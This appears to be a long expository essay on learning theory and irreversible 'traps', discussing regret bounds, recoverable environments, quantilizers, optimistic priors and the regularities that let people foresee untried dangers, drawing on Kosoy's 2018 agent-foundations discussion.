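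In his 2024 book *The Importance of Being Educable*, Valiant added instruction. An educable system can learn from experience, take in knowledge that others state explicitly, and combine the two to deal with new situations. Valiant considers this combination the key to what humans have achieved and other species have not. Instruction saves learners a great deal of experience. For example, a child can learn from one sentence that a mushroom is deadly, though someone may have died before anyone knew this.

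Educability is fairly close to the easier route that Kosoy described, and makes that route more specific. It also supports the critic, because a system that only repeats rewarded actions and avoids unrewarded ones would not be educable. Valiant's model therefore suggests that learning theory can include teaching and reasoning, but would have to be extended to do so.

Teaching can spread knowledge about a trap to billions of people, but it doesn't explain how anybody recognises a new trap for the first time. Molina and Rowland had no teacher who knew what CFCs would do to ozone. Being easy to teach is also dangerous if the teacher is wrong. Valiant warns that people absorb theories more readily than they check them, and a pupil who hears that nuclear war is beneficial cannot safely find out by experience that it isn't.

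### Thinking as learning about computations

When Teller, Konopinski and Marvin studied whether a bomb could ignite the air, most of the physics was already in their textbooks, but they did not know what followed from it. Standard learning theory has no good way to represent this kind of ignorance, because it assumes that an agent knows all the consequences of its beliefs. Describing thinking as learning requires dropping this assumption and treating the result of a long calculation as another unknown fact.

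Scott Garrabrant and colleagues did this for mathematics in 2016 with a method called *logical induction*. Their algorithm gives probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone proves or refutes them. The probabilities work like prices in a betting market, where a share in a true statement eventually pays 1 and a share in a false one pays nothing. The method requires that no trader using an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If the algorithm kept giving a probability of one half to each statement of the form "the nth output of this program is even" when the outputs are always even, a trader could make unlimited profits by repeatedly buying shares at 0.5 and collecting 1. The algorithm must therefore eventually raise its price.

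*My take on agent foundations*, a 2018 post, interprets this condition as exactly what it takes to avoid an "epistemic pit", a pattern of error that the reasoner never escapes. If that interpretation is right, the theorem guarantees something about reasoning itself, which is what the critic thought was missing. But the guarantee holds only in the limit, with no useful bound on how many errors come first. That is tolerable in mathematics, where more proofs keep arriving whatever the reasoner believes, but a civilisation that is wrong about a trap may act on its error before correcting it.

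Kosoy's *metacognitive agents* are meant to connect this kind of reasoning with action. Besides acting on the outside world, a metacognitive agent can run programs on its own computer and learn from the results. Kosoy has sketched how such an agent might deal with traps.

The agent starts with a prior over environments, some of which may contain traps that it cannot safely explore. For any history, real or imaginary, it must be able to calculate quickly how probable each next observation is. It can then run this calculation repeatedly to simulate possible futures, including ones in which it dies, and lose only a little computing time.

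Suppose the agent faces a machine with 30 two-way switches and has a wiring diagram that it trusts. Some settings will permanently jam the machine. The agent can use the diagram to work out whether any particular setting would do so, but there are about a billion settings, too many to check. It simulates a few thousand random settings on its own computer and notices that every one that jams the machine has switch 7 up.

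The agent now forms what Kosoy calls a *metahypothesis*, a hypothesis about the behaviour of the program it has been running. Here the metahypothesis is that nothing jams as long as switch 7 is down. To test it, the agent simulates another 1,000 random settings with switch 7 down, and none of them jams. If 1 per cent of such settings jammed the machine, the probability of seeing no jams in 1,000 trials would be about 1 in 23,000. At this stage, which Kosoy calls metalearning, the agent does not have to balance exploring against avoiding harm, because exploring a simulation harms nothing.

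The agent then turns to the real machine. It keeps switch 7 down and experiments with the other 29 switches, using an ordinary learning algorithm to find out which settings give the most reward. Kosoy calls this stage metacontrol. The agent tries only actions that its calculations have marked as safe, so it should be able to recover from its mistakes.

In the simplest version, the agent finishes its calculations before it acts. In a more realistic version, it calculates while acting and simulates the future from the situation it has reached. If its observations make a useful metahypothesis available, the agent can exploit it from then on. Kosoy calls guarantees of this type opportunistic, because they ensure good results only when such an opportunity arises.

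A metacognitive agent has to do well given what it could feasibly learn about programs in the time it has. This standard would fall between two less satisfactory ones. A theorist could ignore the connection between the results of the agent's programs and the outside world, but that demands too little, since an agent that runs the right program can often secure a better outcome than one that doesn't. Or the theorist could demand that the agent do as well as if it already knew the result of every program, which leads back to agents like AIXI that nobody can build.

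Kosoy has also proposed that such an agent could learn principles of thinking if some of its hypotheses had the form "the beliefs that this program represents are correct". If one of these hypotheses is true, the agent should be able to learn that it is, and then use those beliefs as the starting point for further learning. Similarly, an engineer who has come to trust the conservation of energy rejects designs for perpetual-motion machines without building them.

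She also conjectures that there is always more of this kind to learn. For any correct hypothesis about programs that the agent might hold, there should be a more detailed correct one that it could not reach just by memorising a finite number of results. The condition has to be this strict because memorising one result can be enough to know the output of infinitely many programs. Somebody who memorises that 2 + 2 = 4, for example, knows the output of every program that begins "if 2 + 2 = 4, output 0", but has not discovered any interesting structure.

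Most of this is still a proposal. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that their logical induction algorithm exists and meets its condition, but Kosoy describes her treatment of traps as a sketch of a simplified model. She says an efficient metalearning algorithm probably exists if the metahypotheses are simple enough. She also says her conjecture about mathematics is very probably true but unproven. The sketch does not include a proof that a metacognitive agent will find the right metahypothesis before it has to act.

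Even with a complete proof, a simulation could only reveal what the agent's beliefs already imply. If the wiring diagram leaves out a wire, the agent may simulate the machine a million times and still jam it. A faster computer would not have helped the designers of Castle Bravo, because it would have run the same incomplete model. Metacognition helps when the agent has the information it needs but hasn't worked out what it means. The physicists who studied the ignition of the atmosphere and the chemists who studied CFCs were largely in that position.

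### Three ways to capture thinking

Kosoy endorsed the hypothesis that learning captures most of what people mean by thinking. Capturing a kind of reasoning could mean describing how a person who reasons that way behaves, guaranteeing that they succeed, or explaining why they succeed.

Kosoy has a stronger case than the critic on whether learning theory can describe this kind of reasoning. Any consistent way of behaving is a policy, including that of a chemist who reads the literature, runs a few tests and then campaigns against a gas. But being able to describe the chemist this way shows little. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors can make almost any computable policy Bayes-optimal, so the same vocabulary would fit a chemist who drank every chemical in the laboratory. Valiant's model and metacognitive agents are more informative because they separate what an agent was told or worked out from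 what it tried. The critic's remark that reinforcement learning theory covers only a fragment of human reasoning was fair about the algorithms of 2018, but it is less convincing as a claim about what learning theory could ever describe.

The critic is right, so far, about guarantees. Theorists can prove that a learner will do well on new cases from a familiar source, in environments where mistakes are limited, or in mathematics given unlimited time. None of these results covers a person deciding whether to build the first mirror bacterium. But the critic's alternative, an agent that reasons from a fixed and sensible prior, has no guarantee of success in the real world either. The critic's expectation that such an agent would have a good chance of avoiding very bad outcomes by using what it knows is reasonable, but no theorem supports it.

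Neither side could explain why such reasoning succeeds. Calculations based on laboratory measurements gave the right answer about the atmosphere because nitrogen nuclei behave the same way in both places, and cleverness would not have helped if they didn't. Both sides accepted that a theory needs some such assumption about the environment. The critic wanted an assumption about regularities that let people reason from familiar cases to new ones, such as physical laws that hold throughout space and time. Kosoy first suggested assuming that the environment is favourable, in that a single person or a small group can rarely ruin everything for everyone.

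## Can we assume that the world forgives most mistakes?

Kosoy's suggestion that a small group can rarely ruin everything is a weak assumption by the standards of reinforcement learning. Theorists who prove regret bounds usually assume that the environment is *communicating*, which means that some course of action leads from any state to any other, so nobody can ruin anything for good.

### Worlds with a way back

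*Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) contains one of the best-known results of this kind, which concerns an algorithm called UCRL2. The setting is a Markov decision process with S states and A actions. The environment's *diameter*, D, measures how hard it is to get around. For any two states, some policy gets from the first to the second in the fewest steps on average, and D is the largest of these averages over all pairs.

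UCRL2 counts what has followed each action in each state and works out a margin of error for every reward and every transition probability. Among all the environments within those margins, it picks the one that promises the most reward and follows the best policy for it. Once it has doubled the number of times it has taken some action in some state, it recalculates. With probability at least 1 − δ, its total regret after T steps is at most

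34 × D × S × √(A × T × log(T/δ)).

Total regret here is the undiscounted reward the algorithm has missed compared with the best long-run average, when the reward at each step is between 0 and 1. Apart from the logarithm, the bound grows only as √T, so the average regret per step goes to zero.

The diameter appears in the bound because a learner that tries an inferior action may land in a bad part of the environment and need up to D steps to get back. In a small world with ten states, two actions, a diameter of 10 and δ = 0.05, the bound drops below T only after about 530 million steps. Until then it is uninformative, since no agent can lose more than 1 per step. With a diameter of 100, this takes about 64 billion steps. UCRL2 may learn much faster in practice, but no algorithm can have a guarantee that is independent of the diameter. Jaksch and colleagues also prove that, for any algorithm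 and suitable values of D, S, A and T, some environment causes an expected regret of at least 0.015 × √(D × S × A × T). With ten states, ten actions, a diameter of 10,000 and a million steps, that is 15,000. If D grows with T, staying at a hundredth of it, every algorithm still has an expected regret of at least 1.5 per cent of T in some environment, however large T is.

The jamming feeder can't be unjammed, so D is infinite and so is the upper bound. The two-button panel shows that algorithms really can fail, which an infinite upper bound alone does not prove. UCRL2 is also badly suited to such environments. If it has never tried the right lever, the generous feeder is still within its margins of error, and it presses the lever because that feeder would give the most seeds.

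An infinite diameter does not always mean a trap. Suppose an agent can collect 1/2 per step, or try a door that opens with probability ε on each attempt and leads to a reward of 1 per step. If ε is zero, the agent can never reach the room behind the door, so the diameter is infinite, but trying the door takes only a little time. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) uses a similar example to show that, without prior knowledge, an efficient learner cannot achieve regret that grows only logarithmically with T. It can never rule out a small positive ε, so it has to keep trying the door. The regret of an algorithm tested there grew as √T, which is worse than logarithmic but still a vanishing share of T.

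Bartlett and Tewari relaxed the assumption slightly in *REGAL* (2012). Their bound allows states that the agent leaves for good, whatever it does. It also replaces the diameter with a smaller quantity, roughly how much more total reward a good starting state yields than a bad one. Two equally good rooms a thousand steps apart make the diameter large but barely affect this quantity. But as Jaksch and colleagues point out, the learner must know an upper limit on it in advance. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) still assumes a communicating environment, and its simple limit on the regret that no good learner can avoid grows with the cube of the diameter.

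Taken literally, the assumption is false, because death is irreversible. Kosoy thought it might hold approximately for humanity while the sun supplies energy for repairs, provided nobody pushes too hard in an unusual direction. She also objected that the worst recoverable mistake determines the whole guarantee in bounds like these, even if no sensible agent would make that mistake.

### Recovering from the worst policy

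*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) drops the requirements that the agent can observe the state and that only the present state matters. Thompson sampling is another name for posterior sampling. In the paper's version, the agent keeps to each environment it draws for about as long as it looks ahead.

An alternative is to assume that the environment is *recoverable*. Suppose one agent follows the best policy from the start, and another follows the worst possible policy until time t. In a recoverable environment, the difference between the best values they can still expect at time t goes to zero as t grows. Under this assumption, and some conditions on how the agent discounts the future, the total regret of posterior sampling over T steps grows more slowly than T. The theorem gives no rate, so the agent might need a very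 long time to reach a low average regret.

A feeder can fail this condition even if its jams always clear. Suppose a jam clears after fifty steps, and the second agent causes one just before time t. With a fixed discount factor of γ = 0.99, the agent loses about 39 per cent of the remaining value whenever the jam happens, so this feeder is not recoverable. Leike and colleagues therefore also consider agents that look further ahead as they get older. Under one of their discount schemes, whose horizon grows roughly as √t, the agent loses 22 per cent of the remaining value if the same jam happens at step 10,000 and 2.5 per cent if it happens at step one million.

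Without recoverability, an agent's regret can grow in proportion to T even if the agent knows everything about its environment. For example, a bird with γ = 0.5 would rather eat a full portion now and starve afterwards (worth 0.5 to it) than wait one step and then get 0.9 of a portion at every step for ever (worth 0.45). This choice is correct given the bird's discount rate, but its undiscounted regret grows by 0.9 of a portion at every later step.

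Both environments on the two-button panel fail the test, because the worst policy loses everything at the first step. The single environment Z, where a hidden coin decides which button is good, passes because every policy has the same expected value, even though half of all agents end up with nothing. Recoverability, like the definition of a trap, therefore depends on whether a theorist treats uncertainty as ignorance about which environment the agent is in or as chance within one environment.

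The test is also too strict, because it requires that an agent could recover even from the worst possible policy. If a lamp always hangs above the good button, an agent can do perfectly well, but the environment is not recoverable because the worst policy would press the other button. For most purposes, it would be enough to require recovery from behaviour that sensible agents are likely to show.

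### Do results about capable agents avoid the assumption?

More recent work starts with agents that are already competent. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that anyone who can question such an agent about enough different goals can use its choices to reconstruct how its environment works. This might seem to explain how people foresee dangers, since a person who succeeds at many tasks must know a lot about the consequences of actions.

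But the theorem excludes traps. Its first assumption is that the environment is finite, unchanging and communicating, which means that the agent never loses access to any part of it. The agent can still fail at a particular goal for good, for example if the goal is to reach some state on the next step and it doesn't. The proof depends on the agent keeping this access. To find the probability that action a in state s leads to some other state, it uses goals that require the agent to return to s and take action a many times, which is impossible if the action destroys the agent.

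*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and can't observe everything, but still assumes a communicating environment.

The theorem also leaves room for ignorance of rare accidents. If an action has a probability P of some outcome, and the agent achieves goals with up to n stages with a failure rate of at most δ relative to the best agent, the error in the reconstructed probability is at most

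√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 1/2, n = 100 and δ = 0, this is about 0.07, which is fairly accurate. For P = 1/1,000, it is about 0.0045, more than four times the probability. An agent could be very capable by this standard and still treat a one-in-a-thousand accident as impossible. That is a small fault in a communicating environment, because the agent can repair the damage.

### A baseline that rarely falls into traps

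Kosoy's first proposal allows traps, but assumes that some baseline policy rarely falls into them. This is a much weaker assumption than that recovery is possible from every state. For humanity, the baseline might be how people ordinarily behave, since large numbers of people seldom coordinate on the same untried experiment.

The baseline can then limit the risk of trying something better. A *quantilizer* ranks the actions that the baseline might take and picks at random from the top few per cent. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea from single actions to whole policies, where the danger is a penalty that the agent can't see in its reward. Suppose the agent may enter any state at most 100 times as often as the baseline does. If the baseline has a one-in-a-million chance of entering a fatal state, the agent's chance is at most one in 10,000.

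This limit also restricts what the agent can achieve. If ordinary behaviour would produce a working Moon rocket with a probability of one in a billion, the agent can raise that probability only to one in 10 million. A looser limit would allow a higher chance of success, but also a higher chance of disaster.

On the two-button panel, the assumption does what the agenda requires. A baseline that presses A with probability p falls into the trap with probability 1 − p in X and p in Y. These probabilities add up to 1, so requiring the baseline's risk to stay below 1 per cent excludes at least one of the two environments. The choice of baseline determines which.

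But if the baseline is too cautious, the assumption excludes neither X nor Y. Suppose there is a third button that gives 1/2 per step for ever, and the baseline always presses it. This baseline is perfectly safe in both environments, but an agent still cannot find out whether A or B is the better button without risking everything, and the regrets in the two environments still add up to 1 for every policy. A useful baseline must therefore sometimes take the good actions as well as be safe.

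In the 2018 discussion, the agenda's proponents raised a more basic objection to their own idea. By definition, a learnable class of environments has some learning algorithm that does well in every member once the horizon is long enough, so that algorithm rarely falls into traps there. If it may serve as the baseline, the class meets the assumption automatically, and "some baseline is safe" means little more than "the class is learnable". Theorists could avoid this by restricting the baseline, for instance to policies that need very little computing power. This would allow a reflex such as "press the button under the lamp" but exclude a method that has to simulate a nuclear war.

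The assumption would also have more content if someone named a particular baseline, such as human behaviour before 1900, because people could then ask whether that baseline was safe. The critic did not object to this line of research, but expected that our world does not belong to such a class of environments. The critic also warned against treating an algorithm as safe to run in our world because it handles environments in that class.

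### A sequence of ever stronger learners

A fixed baseline cannot account for dangers that only become possible as people gain knowledge and power. Kosoy therefore speculated about a sequence of learners, A₀, A₁, A₂ and so on, each stronger than the one before. The first learner falls into traps at a rate of at most ε₀ and runs for a time T₀ short enough that

ε₀ × T₀ is far below 1.

The second learner starts from everything the first has observed. With that knowledge, it too has a low trap rate ε₁, and it runs for a time T₁ that keeps ε₁ × T₁ far below 1. The pattern then repeats. Kosoy's example was evolution, then humanity, then single people or small groups, and perhaps later artificial general intelligence. The sequence could also be stages in one agent's exploration.

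Each stage must be long enough to teach the next learner what it needs and short enough to survive. The risks also add up, so a hundred stages with a 1 per cent risk each carry a total risk of about 63 per cent. An endless sequence is safe only if the risks shrink fast enough. For example, if the risk starts at 1 per cent and halves at each stage, the total never exceeds 2 per cent.

The critic objected that humanity can't test theories about nuclear war by starting one. Kosoy replied that she meant the opposite. In her view, people already know from earlier levels that nuclear war is a bad idea, so exploring this level does not involve starting one. She wanted to describe environments where agents consistently learn about traps before they encounter them.

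The ignition calculation of the 1940s fits this pattern well, since harmless experiments had already supplied most of the physics. It is harder to say what made the physicists' environment favourable, as the lamp example shows. An agent that knows the lamp always hangs above the good button is safe, but an agent in the same environment that thinks it possible the lamp always hangs above the bad button lacks the knowledge it needs.

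Kosoy acknowledged this difficulty. Whether the agent learns what it needs in time depends on the whole set of environments it considers possible, not on any single one. The assumption might then just mean that the prior is learnable, which is what it was supposed to explain. The 2018 agenda has a more specific version, in which an agent learns general facts about its world before particular ones. It can learn the general facts safely, and the only traps it faces when learning the particular ones are those it can predict from the general facts.

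### Four billion years without a fatal gene

Evolution is the longest-running learner in the sequence, and Kosoy used it as evidence that total destruction must be hard to cause. Life has existed for about 4 billion years, so for ε₀ × T₀ to be far below 1, the rate at which evolution happens to produce something that ends all life must be far below 1 in 4 billion a year.

Survival alone cannot show that the rate is this low. If traps strike at a constant rate ε, the probability of surviving T years is about e^(−εT). This falls to 5 per cent when εT = 3, so a survivor can rule out only rates above 3/T at 95 per cent confidence. The assumption requires a rate far below 1/T.

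| Learner | Years so far | Trap rate must be far below | Survival rules out only rates above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution | 4 billion | 2.5 in 10 billion a year | 7.5 in 10 billion a year |
| *Homo sapiens* | 200,000 | 5 in a million a year | 15 in a million a year |
| Rival nuclear powers | 77 | 1.3 per cent a year | 3.9 per cent a year |

The gap is the same however long a learner has lasted. A learner with εT = 1 has a 37 per cent chance of surviving, and one with εT = 0.01 has a 99 per cent chance. Survival is therefore less than three times as probable for the safe learner as for the reckless one, which makes it weak evidence of safety even if survivors may count their own survival as evidence. To show that evolution was safe rather than lucky, one needs to look at what it has done.

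Mass extinctions are only partial evidence against a forgiving world. Volcanic eruptions probably caused the worst one, about 252 million years ago, and an asteroid struck at the time of the one that killed off the large dinosaurs. Neither was a learner's own experiment going wrong. They also show that life can recover from enormous losses, although the species that died out did not return.

Oxygen is a better example of a dangerous experiment. Around 2.4 billion years ago, microbes that had evolved a new form of photosynthesis began to fill the air with oxygen. It was poisonous to many of the organisms then alive, and it may also have helped to freeze much of the planet by removing greenhouse gases. A biological invention can therefore change conditions for nearly everything alive. Other organisms eventually adapted, and animals now depend on oxygen.

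On a smaller scale, natural selection can drive a population to destroy itself, which biologists call *evolutionary suicide*. Suppose that grazing animals with a new gene eat faster and leave 10 per cent more offspring than their rivals. In 100 generations, they can go from one in a thousand to 93 per cent of the herd, even if the pasture cannot feed a herd made up of them. Selection favours the gene at every step because its carriers leave more offspring than their neighbours, however much they damage the pasture, and the herd dies out when the pasture fails.

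Such a disaster usually stops at the edge of the population's range, and other species move into the space. Much of evolution's safety seems to come from this separation. A vast number of lineages evolve side by side, and most of them die out. If an average species lasts a million years, its risk of extinction is one in a million a year, 4,000 times the limit for life as a whole.

The evolutionary record gives some evidence that it is hard to destroy all life, but very little that it is hard to destroy a species. The second claim matters more for human survival, because humanity is a single species. Trade, travel and a shared atmosphere also make its experiments less and less independent.

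### An optimistic prior

Kosoy's third proposal puts the favourable assumption into the agent's beliefs. The agent starts with an ordinary prior ξ₀ and lowers the probability of environments where its own policy would do badly:

ξ(μ) = ξ₀(μ) × exp(−β × R(μ)) / Z.

R(μ) is the regret of the agent's policy in environment μ, β sets the strength of the optimism, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This formalises the fixed point that Kosoy suggested in the nuclear war example, because the policy is itself nearly Bayes-optimal for the new prior ξ. The policy makes random errors, so the prior also favours worlds where such errors do little harm.

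The critic called this a hack because such an agent would assume the environment is good to it "in a magical fashion", rather than in the specific ways its knowledge supports. The critic compared this to assuming that things somehow end up lower than expected, instead of having a theory of gravity.

The two-button panel is simple enough to test this objection exactly. Let x be the agent's probability for X, where A is the good button, and let p be its probability of pressing A. Pressing A has an expected value of x, and pressing B has 1 − x. A common way to model random errors is the *softmax* rule, which makes the probability of an action proportional to e raised to k times its expected value. The larger k is, the more reliably the agent picks the better button. This gives

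p = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(2x − 1))).

The agent's regret is 1 − p in X and p in Y. If the ordinary prior treats the two environments equally, the optimistic prior gives

x = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(2p − 1))).

Now write m = 2x − 1 for how far the beliefs lean towards X, and q = 2p − 1 for how far the behaviour leans towards A. The equations become

q = tanh(km/2) and m = tanh(βq/2).

An even split, with m = q = 0, always solves them. When z is small, tanh z is close to z, so adjusting the behaviour to the beliefs and then the beliefs to the behaviour multiplies a slight lean by βk/4. The lean dies away if βk is below 4, but if βk is above 4 it grows until the tanh curve flattens out, and two lopsided solutions appear, one for each button. At β = k = 4, the equations reduce to m = tanh(2m). The positive solution is m ≈ 0.957, so x ≈ 0.979.

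| β and k | Agent's confidence in its favoured button |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50 per cent |
| 2.2 | 75 per cent |
| 3 | 93 per cent |
| 4 | 98 per cent |

An agent with β = k = 4 is therefore about 98 per cent sure that its favoured button is the good one, though it has seen no evidence. If it starts the adjustment 51 per cent confident in button A, successive rounds raise its confidence to 54, 65, 90 and 98 per cent. If it starts at 49 per cent, it ends up just as sure of button B. It expects to lose about 4 per cent of the attainable value, but if a fair coin decides which button is good, it loses half on average, like every other agent. The critic's description is accurate in this case.

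The result changes if the agent can learn safely. Suppose it can also look behind the panel and then press the correct button, for a value of 0.95 in both environments after subtracting 0.05 for looking. With β = k = 4, the lopsided solutions disappear, and the agent returns to an even split between X and Y and looks behind the panel about 75 per cent of the time. Looking works equally well in both environments, so the agent's policy now gives it little reason to prefer one over the other.

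This favours Kosoy, since the prior adds least where the agent can find out the truth, but the effect is fragile. If the penalty for looking is 0.10, a lopsided solution returns, with a confidence of about 81 per cent. Even if the penalty is only 0.05, an agent that makes almost no random errors (k = 200) can remain 98 per cent sure of its button, and then it almost never looks.

### How much optimism is too much?

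Kosoy wanted some optimism to cure Bayesian paranoia, which can make an agent keep its left arm down for ever. In the earlier example, where life is worth 0.90 with the arm down and 0.95 with both arms free, the agent never raises the arm if it puts the probability of hell above about 5 per cent.

Suppose the ordinary prior gives hell 10 per cent, β is 4 and the agent makes no random errors. The equation then has both a bold and a timid solution. In the bold one, the agent lifts its arm, which brings no regret if lifting is safe and a regret of 0.90 if it leads to hell. The optimistic prior therefore cuts the probability of hell to about 0.3 per cent, which justifies lifting the arm. In the timid one, the agent keeps its arm down and has no regret if the hell hypothesis is true, but a regret of 0.05 if it is false. The prior then penalises the safe world slightly, and the probability of hell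 rises to 12 per cent. Kosoy mentioned the possibility of keeping only efficient solutions, meaning those that no other solution improves on. On these numbers that would favour the bold solution, which has an expected regret of 0.003, compared with 0.044 for the timid one, when each is calculated with its own probabilities.

A bold solution exists even if the ordinary prior gives hell a probability of up to 67 per cent. An agent that starts out thinking hell is twice as likely as safety could therefore persuade itself to lift its arm. This would rid it of a needless fear if lifting the arm is harmless, but would trap it in hell otherwise.

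Sunehag and Hutter's *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* takes optimism further, with agents that act on the most promising environment their observations have not yet ruled out. Such an agent lifts its arm however probable hell is, because lifting it would yield 0.95 in the safe world and keeping it down would yield only 0.90. In Kosoy's version, the ordinary prior still matters. Regret lies between 0 and 1, so the correction can change the odds between two environments by a factor of at most e^β, or about 55 when β is 4. Kosoy was sympathetic to Sunehag and Hutter's general direction but not convinced by their formalism.

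UCRL2 is optimistic for the same reason as their agents. In a communicating world, an agent that expects too much soon gets less than it expected and corrects itself, but one that expects too little may never discover its mistake. This argument fails where expecting too much is fatal. Kosoy later proposed a more careful principle, that an agent should be optimistic about uncertainty it can resolve with little loss and pessimistic about uncertainty it can resolve only with a large loss. Such an agent would look behind the panel and test the lever on an ordinary feeder, but it would leave the lever alone if the feeder might jam. To follow the principle, it must know before it acts which mistakes would cause a large loss.

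## Which regularities of the world let people foresee untried dangers?

An agent can tell a fatal mistake from a minor one in advance only if something it has already seen is relevant to the action it has never tried. The critic in the 2018 discussion wanted a theory of intelligence to assume the specific regularities that make this possible, rather than a generally safe world. The critic listed several of these regularities but admitted that they did not yet form an elegant theory.

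### Laws that hold everywhere

The first item on the list is that physical laws are the same at every place and time. An experiment in a laboratory then also reveals what would happen anywhere else the same ingredients meet. For a Markov decision process, one can write this as a restriction on the environment. There is some transformation g, such as moving everything a kilometre east, for which

P(gs′ | gs, ga) = P(s′ | s, a),

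with the same rewards before and after the move. Whatever the agent learns about action a in state s also holds in the transformed state, which it may never have visited.

Such an assumption can greatly improve predictions if it is correct. In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) trained two neural networks on the curve sin(x) between −π and π, then tested them between π and 3π. The network that took x as its input had an average error of 156 per cent of the curve's average size. The network that took sin x and cos x had an average error of 0.3 per cent, although both had fitted the training range equally well. Sin x and cos x repeat every 2π, so using them as inputs amounts to assuming that the curve repeats too, and each new point has the same inputs as a point in the training range. But a certain ninth-degree polynomial stays within about 1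 per cent of the sine curve over the training range, and if it had been the true curve, the second network's predictions would have been 99.8 per cent off.

Symmetry alone doesn't solve the two-button panel. Swapping the labels turns environment X into environment Y, so a rule that treats the buttons alike must exclude both environments or neither. People also can't use uniform laws to learn about ingredients missing from the laboratory, such as the polar clouds that chemists left out of their ozone models.

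### Local causes and fading effects

Physical laws are also local, in that things directly affect only what is next to them. Kosoy's agenda suggests modelling this with a grid of cells, where each cell's next state depends only on its current state and those of its neighbours.

A row of 100 cells, each on or off, has about 10³⁰ possible states, far too many for any agent to visit. But if every cell follows the same rule, and the rule depends only on the cell and its two neighbours, it has eight cases. An agent can see all eight in a small isolated patch and then calculate what any row of 100 cells would do, including rows that would ruin the agent. The damage from an experiment is also limited, because its effects spread at most one cell per step in each direction. Ten steps after an agent changes one cell, at most 21 cells can differ from what they would otherwise have been.

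If three "on" cells never occur side by side in the safe patch, however, the agent knows only seven of the eight cases, and the trap may lie in the eighth. Local effects can also become large, because if each burning cell ignites its neighbours, fire from one spark eventually crosses the whole row.

The critic therefore added that most effects dissipate. Let k be the average number of further events that each event causes. If k is below 1, the disturbance dies out after an average of 1/(1 − k) events in total. That average is 10 for k = 0.9 and 100 for k = 0.99. If k is 1.1, the fiftieth generation is about 107 times the size of the first.

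An agent can often measure k while it is still below 1. Enrico Fermi's team did this in Chicago in 1942 as they built the first nuclear reactor layer by layer. The neutron count rose in proportion to 1/(1 − k), so the team could plot one divided by the count, extend the line to zero, and predict roughly which layer would make the reaction sustain itself before they added it. Dissipation, as a restriction on environments, could mean that k stays below 1 for ordinary acts, or that it rises gradually enough for measurements to give warning.

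The critic counted the butterfly effect as support, although it seems to be a counterexample because a wingbeat may eventually change the date of a storm. The critic argued that nobody can predict what a given wingbeat will do, so a planner can treat such effects as random and work with averages. Similarly, years after an earthquake, what matters is how much health and productive work people lost, not where each brick fell.

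This reasoning fails for things that copy themselves or persist without breaking down. A mirror bacterium would multiply, and CFCs reached the stratosphere because they hardly react with anything in the lower atmosphere. Averages also offer little reassurance if one of the unpredictable outcomes is fatal.

### Small models of large things

Small systems often behave like large ones. A city, for example, behaves somewhat like a nation, so a government can try a policy in one city before imposing it on the whole country. Formally, this requires a map from the states of the large environment to those of the small one that preserves which states lead to which, perhaps after a change of scale.

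Ship designers use scale models to predict the waves a full-size hull will make. The wave pattern depends on the hull's speed divided by the square root of its length, so a model 1/25 as long as the ship makes the same pattern at a fifth of the ship's speed. Friction with the water scales differently, so designers have to calculate it separately.

A danger can also appear only above a certain size. Damp hay gives off heat as it decays. A stack ten times as long, wide and high produces about 1,000 times as much heat but has only 100 times as much surface to lose it through, so a small heap stays cool while a large stack may catch fire. Watching small heaps would not reveal this danger, but somebody who knew that heat production grows with volume and heat loss with surface area could foresee it without building a large stack.

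The difference between these two observers matters for the whole proposal. The outcome is hard to extrapolate because it changes abruptly with size, but the two processes behind it change smoothly, and people can measure them in small heaps. The physicists who studied whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the air also compared energy gained with energy lost, both of which they understood better than the fire.

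### Things that somebody maintains

Dissipation does not apply in a computer, where flipping one bit can have an enormous and entirely predictable effect. The critic observed that such systems usually exist because some agent built and maintains them, so at least some agents can understand important things about them. A visitor to a power station can avoid a disastrous switch by reading its label or asking an engineer. As a restriction, this would require that somebody knows about every small act that has a large and predictable effect, and that others can safely learn about it from them.

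An avalanche slope violates the restriction because a small push can release it and nobody designed it. A landmine violates it in another way, since the people who laid it wanted it to go unnoticed. Engineers may also fail to understand their own machine or die without leaving instructions.

The critic listed other ways agents help one another. Parents make a child's surroundings safer, and evolution or an engineer supplies an agent with beliefs that suit its task. If many copies of an agent try different strategies, the successful ones can take over the resources of those that fail. But this last mechanism requires that one copy's failure not harm the others, which isn't the case if one copy can start a nuclear war.

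### A world that people can repair

Kosoy found these principles reasonable overall, but thought that locality, dissipation and the presence of many agents amount to a special case of a more general principle. She argued that the environment is effectively reversible for the human species as a whole, as long as nobody applies too much "optimization power". She suggested measuring this power by how far a policy departs from a baseline, and perhaps also by how much computation it needs. If people ordinarily take a course of action with probability one in 1,000, choosing it deliberately is a departure of about 10 bits. If the probability is one in a billion, the departure is about 30 bits. The assumption would be that people can recover from any policy below some number of bits.

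The second law of thermodynamics does not rule out repairing damage. Rebuilding a burnt city makes that place more orderly, so disorder must increase somewhere else. The Earth absorbs sunlight and sends the same amount of energy back into space as infrared radiation, which is much cooler and carries away more disorder than the sunlight brought. Life can use this flow to repair damage as long as the sun shines. Kosoy thought one might also allow permanent damage if it stays in one place and enough space remains elsewhere.

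Her reduction works better for some items on the list than for others. Effective reversibility means that an agent can recover from most mistakes, but the agent cannot use this assumption to identify the acts it doesn't cover. The first atomic bomb was one such act, because it was about as far from ordinary behaviour as people had ever gone. Physicists could instead rely on the uniformity of physical laws to apply laboratory results to the whole atmosphere.

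Kosoy acknowledged that systems with a maintainer might extend the theory beyond reversibility, though she was unsure how to formalise the idea or whether it was justified. One attempt would require that an agent can work out the whole environment by studying the part it can return from. She herself objected that this describes a very broad class of priors and gives no way to choose among them.

### Learning in levels

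The 2018 agenda had already proposed a different kind of structure, in which the world divides into levels that an agent can study separately. In a *temporal hierarchy*, processes run at very different speeds. The air molecules in a room collide billions of times a second, so someone heating the room can treat them as having settled at some temperature and ignore the collisions. A *spatial hierarchy* separates processes by size, which is why chemists made progress before physicists discovered quarks.

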